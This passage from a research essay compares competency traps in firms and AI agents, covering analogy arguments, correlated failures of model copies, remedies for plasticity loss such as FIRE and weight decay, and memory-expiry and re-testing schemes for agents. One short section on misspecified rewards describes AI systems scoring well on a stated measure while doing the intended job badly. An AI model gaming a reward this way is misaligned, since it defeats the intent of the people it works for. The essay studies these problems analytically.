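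This was a real silent change, but an agent with no history would have leaked the same messages, because the change was hidden inside the tool. Earlier good results may have had more influence on the people who had installed the program and kept accepting its updates.

No public report of a 2026 incident seems to establish that an agent failed after a tool changed because of its experience with the old version. Such failures may have happened anyway, since the reports may lack the evidence to identify them. Investigators would need to know what was in the agent's memory, which version of the tool it had used before, and whether the same agent would have succeeded with an empty memory. Companies seldom publish any of this.

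### Unfamiliar conditions, with experience as a suspect

Unfamiliar conditions are enough to explain the sepsis alerts, the electricity forecasts and the Go games. They are also enough to explain most of Waymo's freeway incidents, unless the priority given to other hazards turns out to have caused those. No one seems to have shown that a less experienced system would have done better in any of these cases.

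Waymo's confirmation rule and Zillow's expansion are the most plausible examples of harm from experience, though in both cases the company did most of the learning. Each company got good results from a procedure, then relied on it at a larger scale, where it failed. Poor planning or competition could also explain each case, and the public evidence can't rule that out. The controlled tests of changed tools remain much better evidence about harm to the AI system itself than any of these incidents.

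## How far does the comparison between firms and AI agents hold?

Controlled tests of AI agents have so far used small services, short histories and a limited number of models, while research on firms covers whole industries over decades. The research on firms could help fill these gaps, but only if firms and agents are alike in ways that give us reason to expect further similarities. Two things can have a lot in common without meeting that condition.

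### When a similarity counts as evidence

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was looking for drugs to treat spasms. One compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which only morphine had done before. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and eventually people confirmed this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) treats this as an argument by analogy. Someone making such an argument uses known similarities between a source (here morphine) and a target (meperidine) to predict a similarity that nobody has observed yet.

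The philosopher Mary Hesse set three conditions for arguments by analogy in science. The source and the target must share observable features. In the source, those features must be causally connected to the predicted one, and nothing should rule out the same kind of connection in the target. Finally, the target must not lack anything essential to that connection. Paul Bartha, a later philosopher, starts from the connection instead of the resemblance. He requires the arguer to explain first how the known and predicted features are connected in the source, and then to check whether the target lacks anything the connection depends on.

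We can't judge how well evidence about firms applies to AI agents by counting similarities. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes life on Mars somewhat more plausible. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because cold is an obstacle to it. Similarly, a team of agents with a manager and reviewers is more like a company than a single agent is, but the team is less likely to repeat the calendar agent's mistake if the reviewers check what a service has stored.

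### A collapse and a mechanism, in numbers

*What is so special about analogue simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2022) expresses Hesse's conditions as probabilities. On this account, a similarity between the source and the target supports a prediction mainly by supporting a bridge hypothesis that the two are alike in the relevant causes.

Suppose that nobody has tested a certain commercial agent. Let *H* be the hypothesis that its experience will leave it worse off than a novice after a silent change, and let *G* be the bridge hypothesis that firms and agents get stuck for the same reason. Suppose also that *H* has a probability of 60% if *G* is true and 20% if it is false. Then

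P(*H*) = 0.6 × P(*G*) + 0.2 × (1 − P(*G*)).

If *G* starts at 25%, *H* starts at 30%.

Suppose someone reads about a famous company that collapsed after decades of success. Such stories would exist whether or not firms and agents get stuck for the same reason. Say the chance of coming across one is 95% if *G* is true and 90% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the story raises the probability of *G* from 25% to 26% and of *H* from 30% to 30.4%.

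Suppose instead that researchers find the same step toward failure in firms and agents: after succeeding, both stop consulting the sources most likely to contradict them. If this finding has a probability of 80% when *G* is true and 20% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4. The probability of *G* rises to 57% and that of *H* to 43%.

These invented numbers show why the size of a collapse matters so little. Polaroid's bankruptcy was dramatic, but firms go bankrupt for many reasons unrelated to how they learn. The curved tail was informative because only morphine had produced it before. The comparison also has a limit. Even certainty about *G* would raise the probability of *H* only to 60%, because this agent might share the cause and still have some protection that firms lack. A direct test of the agent could raise it above 60%.

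Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can make a hypothesis more probable. Bartha argues that it can only make the hypothesis worth investigating, partly because the facts in an analogy are usually old, so a careful reasoner has already taken them into account. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) replies that this problem disappears when the facts come from a new experiment on the source of the analogy. If so, another retelling of Kodak's history should not change a well-informed person's beliefs about AI agents, but a new randomized experiment with managers could.

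### Two fields that share their ideas

Management theory and AI research describe learning in very similar terms, but many of those terms have the same origin, so the similarity is weaker evidence for comparing firms with AI agents than it seems. *Organizations as Artificial Intelligences* (Csaszar and Steinberger, 2022) reviews more than 100 works that depend on ideas from AI to study organizations.

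March's account of exploration and exploitation built on John Holland's 1975 book about genetic algorithms, programs that search for good solutions by repeatedly altering and recombining the best ones so far. Holland had used multi-armed bandits to analyse the balance between trying new solutions and staying close to known ones. March's model of members learning from a shared code is a kind of genetic algorithm, and Denrell and March's hot stove effect came from a model of reinforcement learning. So when organizational research and AI research describe the same trade-off, they are partly repeating one idea, and their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

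A theorem that covers every learner that sees only the results of its own choices applies to any agent that meets its assumptions, with no need for an analogy to firms. The evidence from firms is still useful because it shows that the problem can be large in practice.

Csaszar and Steinberger also point out that organization theorists often keep using the ideas they borrowed from AI after AI research has moved on. In most models of organizational search, the learner knows nothing about its options until it tries them. A language model starts with extensive knowledge from text and can read documentation. The search models therefore probably overstate how much a modern agent has to learn by trial and error. They also leave out errors caused by the agent's existing beliefs.

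The philosopher John Norton argues more generally that no rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each analogy depends on particular facts about the two cases. But once researchers have established those facts about agents, the comparison with firms may add little. This objection seems largely right about proof, but the comparison can still suggest which facts to look for, as the curved tail led researchers to test meperidine for pain relief. Norton's view also implies that a single verdict on firms and agents would be too crude, and that each mechanism should be judged separately.

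### Feedback, skill and search

*Selective feedback* affects both firms and agents, since they mostly see results only for the actions they take. The main exception is pretraining, where the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, so the model gets the right answer even when its prediction is wrong. The hot stove effect should therefore be a concern in reinforcement learning and agent memory, but much less so in pretraining. Both firms and agents can reduce the problem by learning without acting, as when a firm watches its rivals or an agent reads documentation.

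Like firms, AI agents can become more skilled with use if developers keep training their weights. An agent with frozen weights can improve this way only through memory, and without memory it doesn't get better at a task such as making bookings, however many times it repeats it.

Even with memory, a frozen agent may not face the slow start that made switching look like a mistake at the claims office. Calendar agents with complete documentation nearly always got the current procedure right without practice, so an experienced agent would have lost almost nothing by trying it. A slow start therefore probably doesn't explain the calendar agents' failures, though it could matter for work that takes many attempts to master, such as operating an unfamiliar program through its screen.

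*Less search after success* appears in both firms and AI agents, but possibly for different reasons. Successful players in the simulated phone company bought less advice from their critics, and experienced calendar agents rarely searched the documentation. The players may have bought less because they were more satisfied and confident, while the agents may simply have continued the pattern they saw. Most agents also copied a check when a researcher's example included one, which fits imitation better than complacency. If imitation is the cause, advice meant for complacent managers may not help agents.

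### Expectations and rewards

*Fixed ways of interpreting events* have a partial counterpart in a model's expectations. Kasper's engineers explained away evidence of a problem when faced with Canon's machine, and GPT-5.5 did the same when faced with the unusually encoded log files.

However, a model's expectations come mostly from training on other people's text, not from its own success with a procedure. An agent with an empty memory has the same expectations as an experienced copy because they share the same weights. Comparing an experienced agent with a novice created only by clearing its memory would therefore miss any rigidity these expectations cause.

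Expectations may also be easier to correct in a model. At the photolithography firms, expectations were built into how departments divided the work and which engineers talked to each other, so changing them meant reorganizing people. Agents on altered computers recovered most of their lost success when the instructions stated exactly what had changed. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* notes that a platform's list of available actions is separate from the model's weights, so an operator can sometimes change what an agent considers without retraining it. But someone first has to know what to tell the agent or add to the list.

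*Rewards that measure the wrong thing* can entrench a bad procedure in both firms and AI agents. *Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) compares machine learning systems with corporations, since both pursue a measurable goal within limits. It draws on Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's comparison of an AI system's reward with an employment contract. Neither a reward nor a contract can list everything the designer or employer wants, so a system or worker may score well on the stated measure while doing the intended job badly. The carmaker judged its supervisors on labour productivity, which gave them a reason to keep large stocks of parts. An agent that earned a reward for every acknowledged booking would have no reason to check the guest list. The comparison holds well during training. After that, a frozen agent earns no further rewards, although it may keep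 the habits that earlier rewards produced.

LaCroix and Bengio also argue that a system that pursues a goal under explicit limits tends to end up at those limits. They prove this only for a simple class of problems, but the tendency could make a system brittle when limits change. Suppose a service accepts 100 requests a minute and an agent has learned to send exactly 100. If the service lowers its limit to 80, that agent will exceed it, while an agent that sends 60 will be unaffected. A company that runs its lorries at the maximum legal weight has the same problem if the law lowers that maximum. Firms and agents are similar in this respect, but this isn't a competency trap, because a newly trained agent that had learned to use the full limit would be just as exposed.

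In their larger argument, LaCroix and Bengio use AI to draw conclusions about firms. They suggest that broad principles might govern corporations better than precise rules, because deep learning succeeded where hand-written rules had failed. They list the similarities in a table and acknowledge that they have not listed any differences. By Bartha's standard, the argument is unfinished, because the differences are where a comparison would fail.

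### Politics, customers and old profits

Internal politics, demands from existing customers and fear of undercutting old products are specific to firms. They explain much of what happened at the disk drive makers, and perhaps at Polaroid, where senior managers overruled the digital imaging group. An agent has no department or existing business to protect. Engineers could build an agent from parts with conflicting goals, but the tests of experienced agents give no evidence that such conflicts caused their failures.

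The agent's operator may have all of these motives, though. Suppose a company sells a scheduling agent that works with an old calendar service, and 300 customers have built their own software around it. Moving to a better service would annoy those customers and reduce the income from supporting the old one, so the company keeps postponing the move. The agent keeps calling the old service because it has access to nothing else. Trying the agent with the new service in a test environment could distinguish this from a failure to adapt. If the agent does well there, the obstacle is the operator.

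*Rethinking Artificial Intelligence* (Journal of Management Studies) defines AI as a capability that arises only when people and algorithms work together, not as a separate entity inside an algorithm. This definition raises a deeper objection, because comparing a firm with an agent would then mean comparing a whole organization with one of its parts.

This objection is strong for many deployed systems. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars depended on remote workers, and the cars and workers together caused the delays. The objection is weaker for the calendar agents, because they had the tools, the documentation and a way to check the result, and nobody else took part in the decision. Whether an agent repeats an outdated call depends on the agent, but how long its users suffer for it also depends on the operator's staff.

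### Resetting and copying

Developers can clear an agent's memory, return it to an earlier version, or copy it and give each copy a different history, none of which anyone can do with a firm. They can also simulate the same tool failure a thousand times before anyone relies on the agent. Companies rehearse crises too, but they can't erase their managers' memories before repeating the exercise.

These abilities are most useful for studying the effects of experience. Ye, for example, could expose copies of one agent to different changes after an identical history.

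Resets and earlier versions offer only limited protection against a regime change. Clearing the memory also removes facts that are still correct. Going back to an earlier version can undo damage from recent training, but that version's knowledge of the world is older, so its expectations may be further out of date. After a silent change, an operator may not know that a reset is necessary. Simulated changes help only with the kinds of change that testers can imagine, and the model trained on AGNI's changes improved little on changes from another source.

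### Many copies, one mistake

Copying also has a disadvantage, because copies can fail together. Suppose a change in the law affects 100 companies, and each has a 5% chance of misreading it. If they judge it independently, about five will misread it, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. Now suppose all 100 rely on copies of one agent with the same 5% chance of error, and the copies always agree. The average number of failures is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 companies will misread the change.

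Extra copies also add little as reviewers. If three reviewers each judge a call correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct 89.6% of the time. Three copies that always make the same errors are correct 80% of the time, the same as one copy. Csaszar and Steinberger describe methods that combine several models by averaging or voting. Many of these methods train the models on different samples or features of the data so that they don't all make the same errors.

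Real copies of a model don't always agree, because they may have different memories and their outputs are partly random. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 40% of the calendar study's runs with out-of-date experience and incomplete documentation, but that doesn't establish whether a large group of its copies would fail together. The 40% is an average over several kinds of change, and the copies may all have handled some kinds well and others badly. Finding out would require repeating the same change many times with the same model.

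Firms can share mistakes too, since they copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. But the people in them usually still work in somewhat different ways. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, argue that this variety helps organizations learn well. People develop different ways of working as they deal with their surroundings, and replacing their decisions with machine learning could reduce the range of routines inside an organization.

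Suppose a bank has 50 branches, and each deals with late payments in its own way. When the economy changes, one branch may already have a method that suits the new conditions, and the others can copy it. If a single model makes the decisions in every branch, there may be no better method to copy. The bank would then resemble March's simulated organization after all its members had come to agree. March's organization could still hire recruits who disagreed, but another copy of the same agent, with the same memory, would bring no new beliefs.

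## What keeps an experienced learner adaptable, and what does it cost?

A firm that never tries a new procedure, a network that learns slowly from new data, and an agent that relies on an outdated note need different remedies. Deleting the note, for example, won't restore the network's ability to learn quickly. Most remedies also have drawbacks during the long periods when nothing changes.

### Running the old business and the new one together

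*Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation* defines organizational ambidexterity as the capacity to balance the two. Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman, who did much to popularize the idea, recommend putting the new business in a separate unit with its own staff and processes, linked to the old business only through senior management. In 2004 they reported on 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. More than 90% of those with this structure reached their goals, compared with about a quarter of those run inside existing departments and none of those run by other kinds of team. But the groups were small, and the firms had chosen their own structures.

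Larger reviews also favour ambidexterity, with reservations. Kerry (2019), in *Learning organizational ambidexterity*, combined 50 studies and found that exploration and exploitation together explain more of the variation in performance than either does alone. *Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance*, another meta-analysis, found stronger effects in studies that used subjective ratings of performance or measured everything at one point in time. This calls for caution, because successful firms may be able to afford both activities, and their managers may rate everything more highly.

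*Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity* covers 114 studies of 33,492 organizations. It found that separate units help firms balance exploration and exploitation, especially in high-technology industries, but that service firms do better without them. These averages don't show how ambidextrous firms cope with a single abrupt change.

### Why IBM and Microsoft gave up their separate units

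A separate unit protects a new business from the old one's habits, but the two businesses may still have to share something. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) shows how such sharing undid two units that had learned their new markets well.

IBM set up its personal computer division in Florida in 1980, with a direct line to the chief executive, and gave it a year to produce a computer. IBM's normal process might have taken two or three. The division bought parts from outside suppliers and sold through shops such as Sears. Any senior manager who objected had to travel to headquarters at once to explain why, and for a year nobody did. By 1984 the division had revenues of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company on its own.

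But the division shared IBM's reputation. Personal computer buyers wanted new models quickly and accepted some failures, whereas mainframe customers paid for reliability. When the PCjr, a home model, sold poorly and another model later had faulty hard drives, the mainframe business complained that the division was damaging IBM's name. IBM's sales force also resented losing commissions to the shops. In January 1985, IBM ended what remained of the division's independence. New models then had to go through company-wide consultation, and rivals began releasing faster machines first.

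At Microsoft, a separate internet group grew to about 4,500 people and caught up with Netscape's web browser. The group wanted its browser to run on every computer, including those with old versions of Windows, while the Windows division wanted customers to upgrade. Once Microsoft was winning the browser contest, it put the Windows division in charge of the browser.

Bresnahan and colleagues call a reputation of this kind a necessarily shared asset, because a firm can't divide it without selling the new business. The histories of IBM and Microsoft show that a firm can solve the learning problem and still give up the new business. Bresnahan and colleagues don't claim that either company chose irrationally, since mainframes and Windows were extremely profitable. Two histories also can't show that independence for the new business would have kept IBM ahead in a market full of cheap copies.

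### Replacing a network's least useful units

Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues developed against plasticity loss, replaces a few of a network's units while ordinary training continues. After each training step, it does the following:

1. It updates a running score of each unit's usefulness, *u*, by the rule

   *u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|,

   where *h* is the unit's output and the *w* are its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if later units ignore it.
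2. It exempts units below a minimum age.
3. It picks a tiny share of the remaining units, those with the lowest scores, and gives them new random incoming weights. It sets their outgoing weights to zero.

A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't disturb what the network already does. But its score also starts at zero, so without the exemption the method would soon replace it again. In one experiment the replacement rate was 0.00001 per step, or about one replacement every 200 steps in a layer of 512 units.

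Continual backpropagation kept networks learning through Dohare and colleagues' long task sequences. But it can make a network forget, because the score it uses to choose which units to reset reflects recent data, so a unit that matters only for an old task may score low. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) found that this method and two others that reset individual units did poorly overall on image datasets that grew in stages. They suggest that keeping a network able to fit new data improves its accuracy on unseen images only slightly.

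### Resetting the whole network

A full reset gives every weight in the network a new random value. This undoes any harm from long training but also erases everything the network learned, so developers need the old data to train it again. In Han and colleagues' image tests, accuracy dropped sharply after each full reset. A small language model (0.1 billion parameters) did worse after a reset than one that had kept training, even though the latter had lost plasticity.

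Shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams proposed for networks that receive data in batches, is milder. It multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise, so a large weight of 4 might become 2.1. Training can then change the weights more easily, and the network keeps part of what it learned. The developer has to choose how far to shrink the weights, because shrinking them too little doesn't restore plasticity and shrinking them too much erases useful knowledge.

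FIRE avoids most of this tuning. A layer's weights form a matrix, *W*, which stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. After long training, some directions may dominate while others nearly vanish. FIRE looks for the matrix *W′* that is closest to *W* and stretches all directions equally:

minimize ‖*W* − *W′*‖² subject to *W′*ᵀ*W′* = *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. If *W* stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.2, *W′* stretches both by 1. To get close to *W′* cheaply, FIRE first scales the whole matrix down and then repeatedly replaces each stretch *x* with 1.5*x* − 0.5*x*³. A stretch of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

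Five rounds were enough for good results, and FIRE added less than 1% to training time. Accuracy hardly dropped after a FIRE reset, and FIRE matched or beat shrink-and-perturb in most tests. The small language model also did well after FIRE when its initial training had gone on far too long. However, Han and colleagues assumed that the old data would still be available, so FIRE may cause more forgetting for a developer who can no longer train on it. They also didn't test large language models.

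### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a setting λ. With a learning rate of 0.001, the usual λ of 0.1 removes 0.01% of a weight per step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* tested higher values of λ in models with up to four billion parameters. The table compares the λ that gave the best predictions after pretraining with the λ that gave the best results after further training on reasoning tasks.

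| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining | Best λ after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the developer would have to accept a slightly worse pretrained model to get a better one after further training. The other drawbacks are negligible. But the best weight decay values fell when pretraining was longer, so they may be lower still for heavily trained commercial models. Each model also went through only one round of further training, so the results don't show whether strong weight decay would keep a model adaptable through many rounds.

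### Expiry dates for an agent's memory

An agent with frozen weights needs a way to drop outdated notes while keeping the ones that are still correct. The simplest method is to let notes fade with age. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) tested a memory system of this kind, MemoryBank, on a simulated shopping website. MemoryBank's success rate fell from 85% to 20% after the site changed. Age is a poor guide to which notes are outdated, because a change can make recent notes wrong and leave older ones correct.

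A service can instead signal when an agent's note has expired. Wu (2026) tested this in *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* with a billing service that returns a suggested correction whenever it rejects a request. Agents save these corrections for later. Each correction lists the data table it depends on, and every response from the service includes the current version of each table. If that table's version has changed, the agent's software deletes the correction.

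Deleting too much can hurt performance. Suppose a table lists discount codes for 20 customer plans and one code changes. Deleting everything based on that table throws away 19 good notes. In Wu's tests, deletion by whole table reduced first-try success on the related requests to zero for five of seven models. Deleting only the affected rows avoided this and used 29% to 33% fewer tokens than the baseline on four models. The extra information made the service's responses 15% longer.

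Wu found no failures of the version system in about 9,400 episodes, but this mainly shows that the test service updated its version numbers correctly, which a real provider might forget to do. Some agents also ignored good notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 always applied a valid correction on its first try, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so at most 11% of the time because it wouldn't add fields that the original request lacked.

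A warning label, which barely helped the calendar agents, leaves the agent to decide how far to trust an outdated claim. Software can remove that decision by deleting the claim or by withholding it, as in the memory for coding agents that *EA-Graph* (2026) describes. *PACMI* adds that outdated memories can still be useful, so a system should keep a history of them. For instance, an agent might need the old calendar format to read old records.

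### Testing memories again

If the provider doesn't announce a change, an agent can test its notes, but few systems do. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that most libraries of saved skills don't re-test a procedure before using it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls version tracking and format checks on saved tool use "essential but rarely implemented".

GLOVE, Yin and Du's system, compares the result of each action with the results stored for the same action in the same situation. If the new results are repeatedly surprising, it tries the action again several times and replaces the old records. It can also re-test a suspect record when the agent would avoid the action.

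That ability made a large difference in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. Yin and Du changed the grid twice and compared GLOVE with simpler ways of updating memory. Every method succeeded in all 20 rounds before the first change.

| Way of updating memory | Successes after first change (of 20) | Successes after second change (of 20) | Total successes in 310 actions |
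|---|---|---|---|
| GLOVE | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Keep the latest result | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Keep a few recent results | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Sliding window | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Give recent results more weight | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Reset when a detector finds a change | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Clear records periodically | 5 | 7 | 18 |

After the first change, moving down from one position led into a hole, and the agents learned to avoid that move. The second change made the move safe again, but the agent that kept only the latest result never moved down in 381 actions, so it never discovered the change. This is the hot stove effect in an agent's memory. Periodically clearing the records restored exploration but also deleted good records.

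GLOVE used 30 of its 310 actions for re-testing. One trial is enough to test an action that always has the same result, but testing takes many more trials when results are random. By Yin and Du's formula for a guaranteed level of accuracy, it takes about 220 trials to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

Some actions, such as sending a customer an invoice, are also unsafe to repeat just to gather evidence. Yin and Du therefore tested a version that stops using a suspect record and waits for ordinary work to supply new evidence. It recovered from the two changes at rounds 32 and 54, compared with 26 and 45 for the version that repeated actions.

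A re-test must also check what has changed. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a shared skill library that tests saved web requests every six hours and flags missing fields. It runs only requests that are safe to repeat, so it might miss a change in how a service books meetings. A format check would also miss a priority scale whose order had been reversed. *ProbeID* (2026) tests tools before an agent uses them, but it rejected only three of seven changed tools. For three of the four it accepted, it had only one earlier test for comparison, which was too few to judge how much the tool's answers normally varied.

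### Varied training and deliberate faults

Developers can also prepare an agent for change before anyone uses it. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, varying the cube's size, the friction and other conditions, and then froze its weights. When the researchers erased the network's short-term memory or altered the simulated physics partway through a test, it slowed down and then recovered, so it had learned to adjust to its current conditions. The training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the real hand still solved only 20% of the hardest scrambles.

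Language-model agents can benefit too, as the training on AGNI's changed tasks showed, although it helped little with changes from another source.

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how a system responds. Netflix did this with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down Netflix's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to fix any problems. To test whether an agent's experience is harmful, a developer could repeat the calendar study's comparison of experienced agents with novices, using the service the agent will work with. The developer would have to check what the service stored and, as Xu and colleagues recommend, let the agent build up its history by doing the work itself.

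Such tests require many runs. If a certain change makes an agent fail 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing ten kinds of change after three lengths of experience would take 1,770 runs, not counting the runs for novices. Fault injection also only shows developers what to fix, and doesn't make an agent more adaptable by itself.

### Which remedies need somebody to notice the change?

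Some of these remedies work continuously or on a schedule, whereas others need a sign that something has changed.

| Remedy | Does anyone have to detect the change? |
|---|---|
| Separate unit for exploration | No, if it already exists when the change comes |
| Continual backpropagation, weight decay | No |
| Full reset, shrink-and-perturb, FIRE | Not on a fixed schedule; otherwise, the developer must decide when |
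| Expiry by age | No |
| Expiry by version number | Yes, the provider has to announce it |
| GLOVE | Yes, some result has to look different |
| Varied training | Not during training, but the agent usually has to notice the change in use |
| Fault injection | No, because the tester causes the change |

Even the remedies for networks help a deployed agent with frozen weights only once somebody notices a problem and retrains it.

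Yin and Du point out that no method based on experience can detect a change in the world if neither the agent's observations nor its feedback changes. Some of the calendar agents got around this limit by reading back each result, which gave them different evidence, but an agent has to do this every time.

Whether checking every booking is worthwhile depends on how often the service changes and how much damage each change does. Suppose a check costs 3 cents and the service changes silently once in 10,000 bookings, so the checks cost $300 per change. If an unnoticed change would spoil 200 meetings at $5 each, the checks prevent $1,000 of damage and are clearly worth it. If users would notice after 20 meetings, the damage would be only $100, and checking one booking in ten might be better.

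### Did management research suggest anything new?

Machine learning researchers seem to have found most of the organizational remedies independently. Continual backpropagation resembles March's turnover result, since both restore variety by bringing in random newcomers, but it grew out of earlier work by Rupam Mahmood and Richard Sutton on generating and testing new units. It is also more selective than March's model, where anyone may leave and nobody protects the recruits. The falsely favourable reports about exploring that Levinthal and March describe work much like the bonus that UCB methods give to rarely tried options. In 1990, a year before March's paper on exploration, Sutton described a learner with a bonus for actions it had not tried recently, which helped it discover when a shortcut opened in a maze.

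The IBM history is more useful to companies that run agents than to designers of learning methods. A company might let one copy of its agent try new procedures while another does the regular work. If both use the same customer accounts, the first copy's mistakes will annoy the second one's customers, and managers may stop the experiment after its first visible failure. Software engineers already know to use separate test accounts, but they may think less often about who can end the experiment and whether that person is responsible for the regular work.
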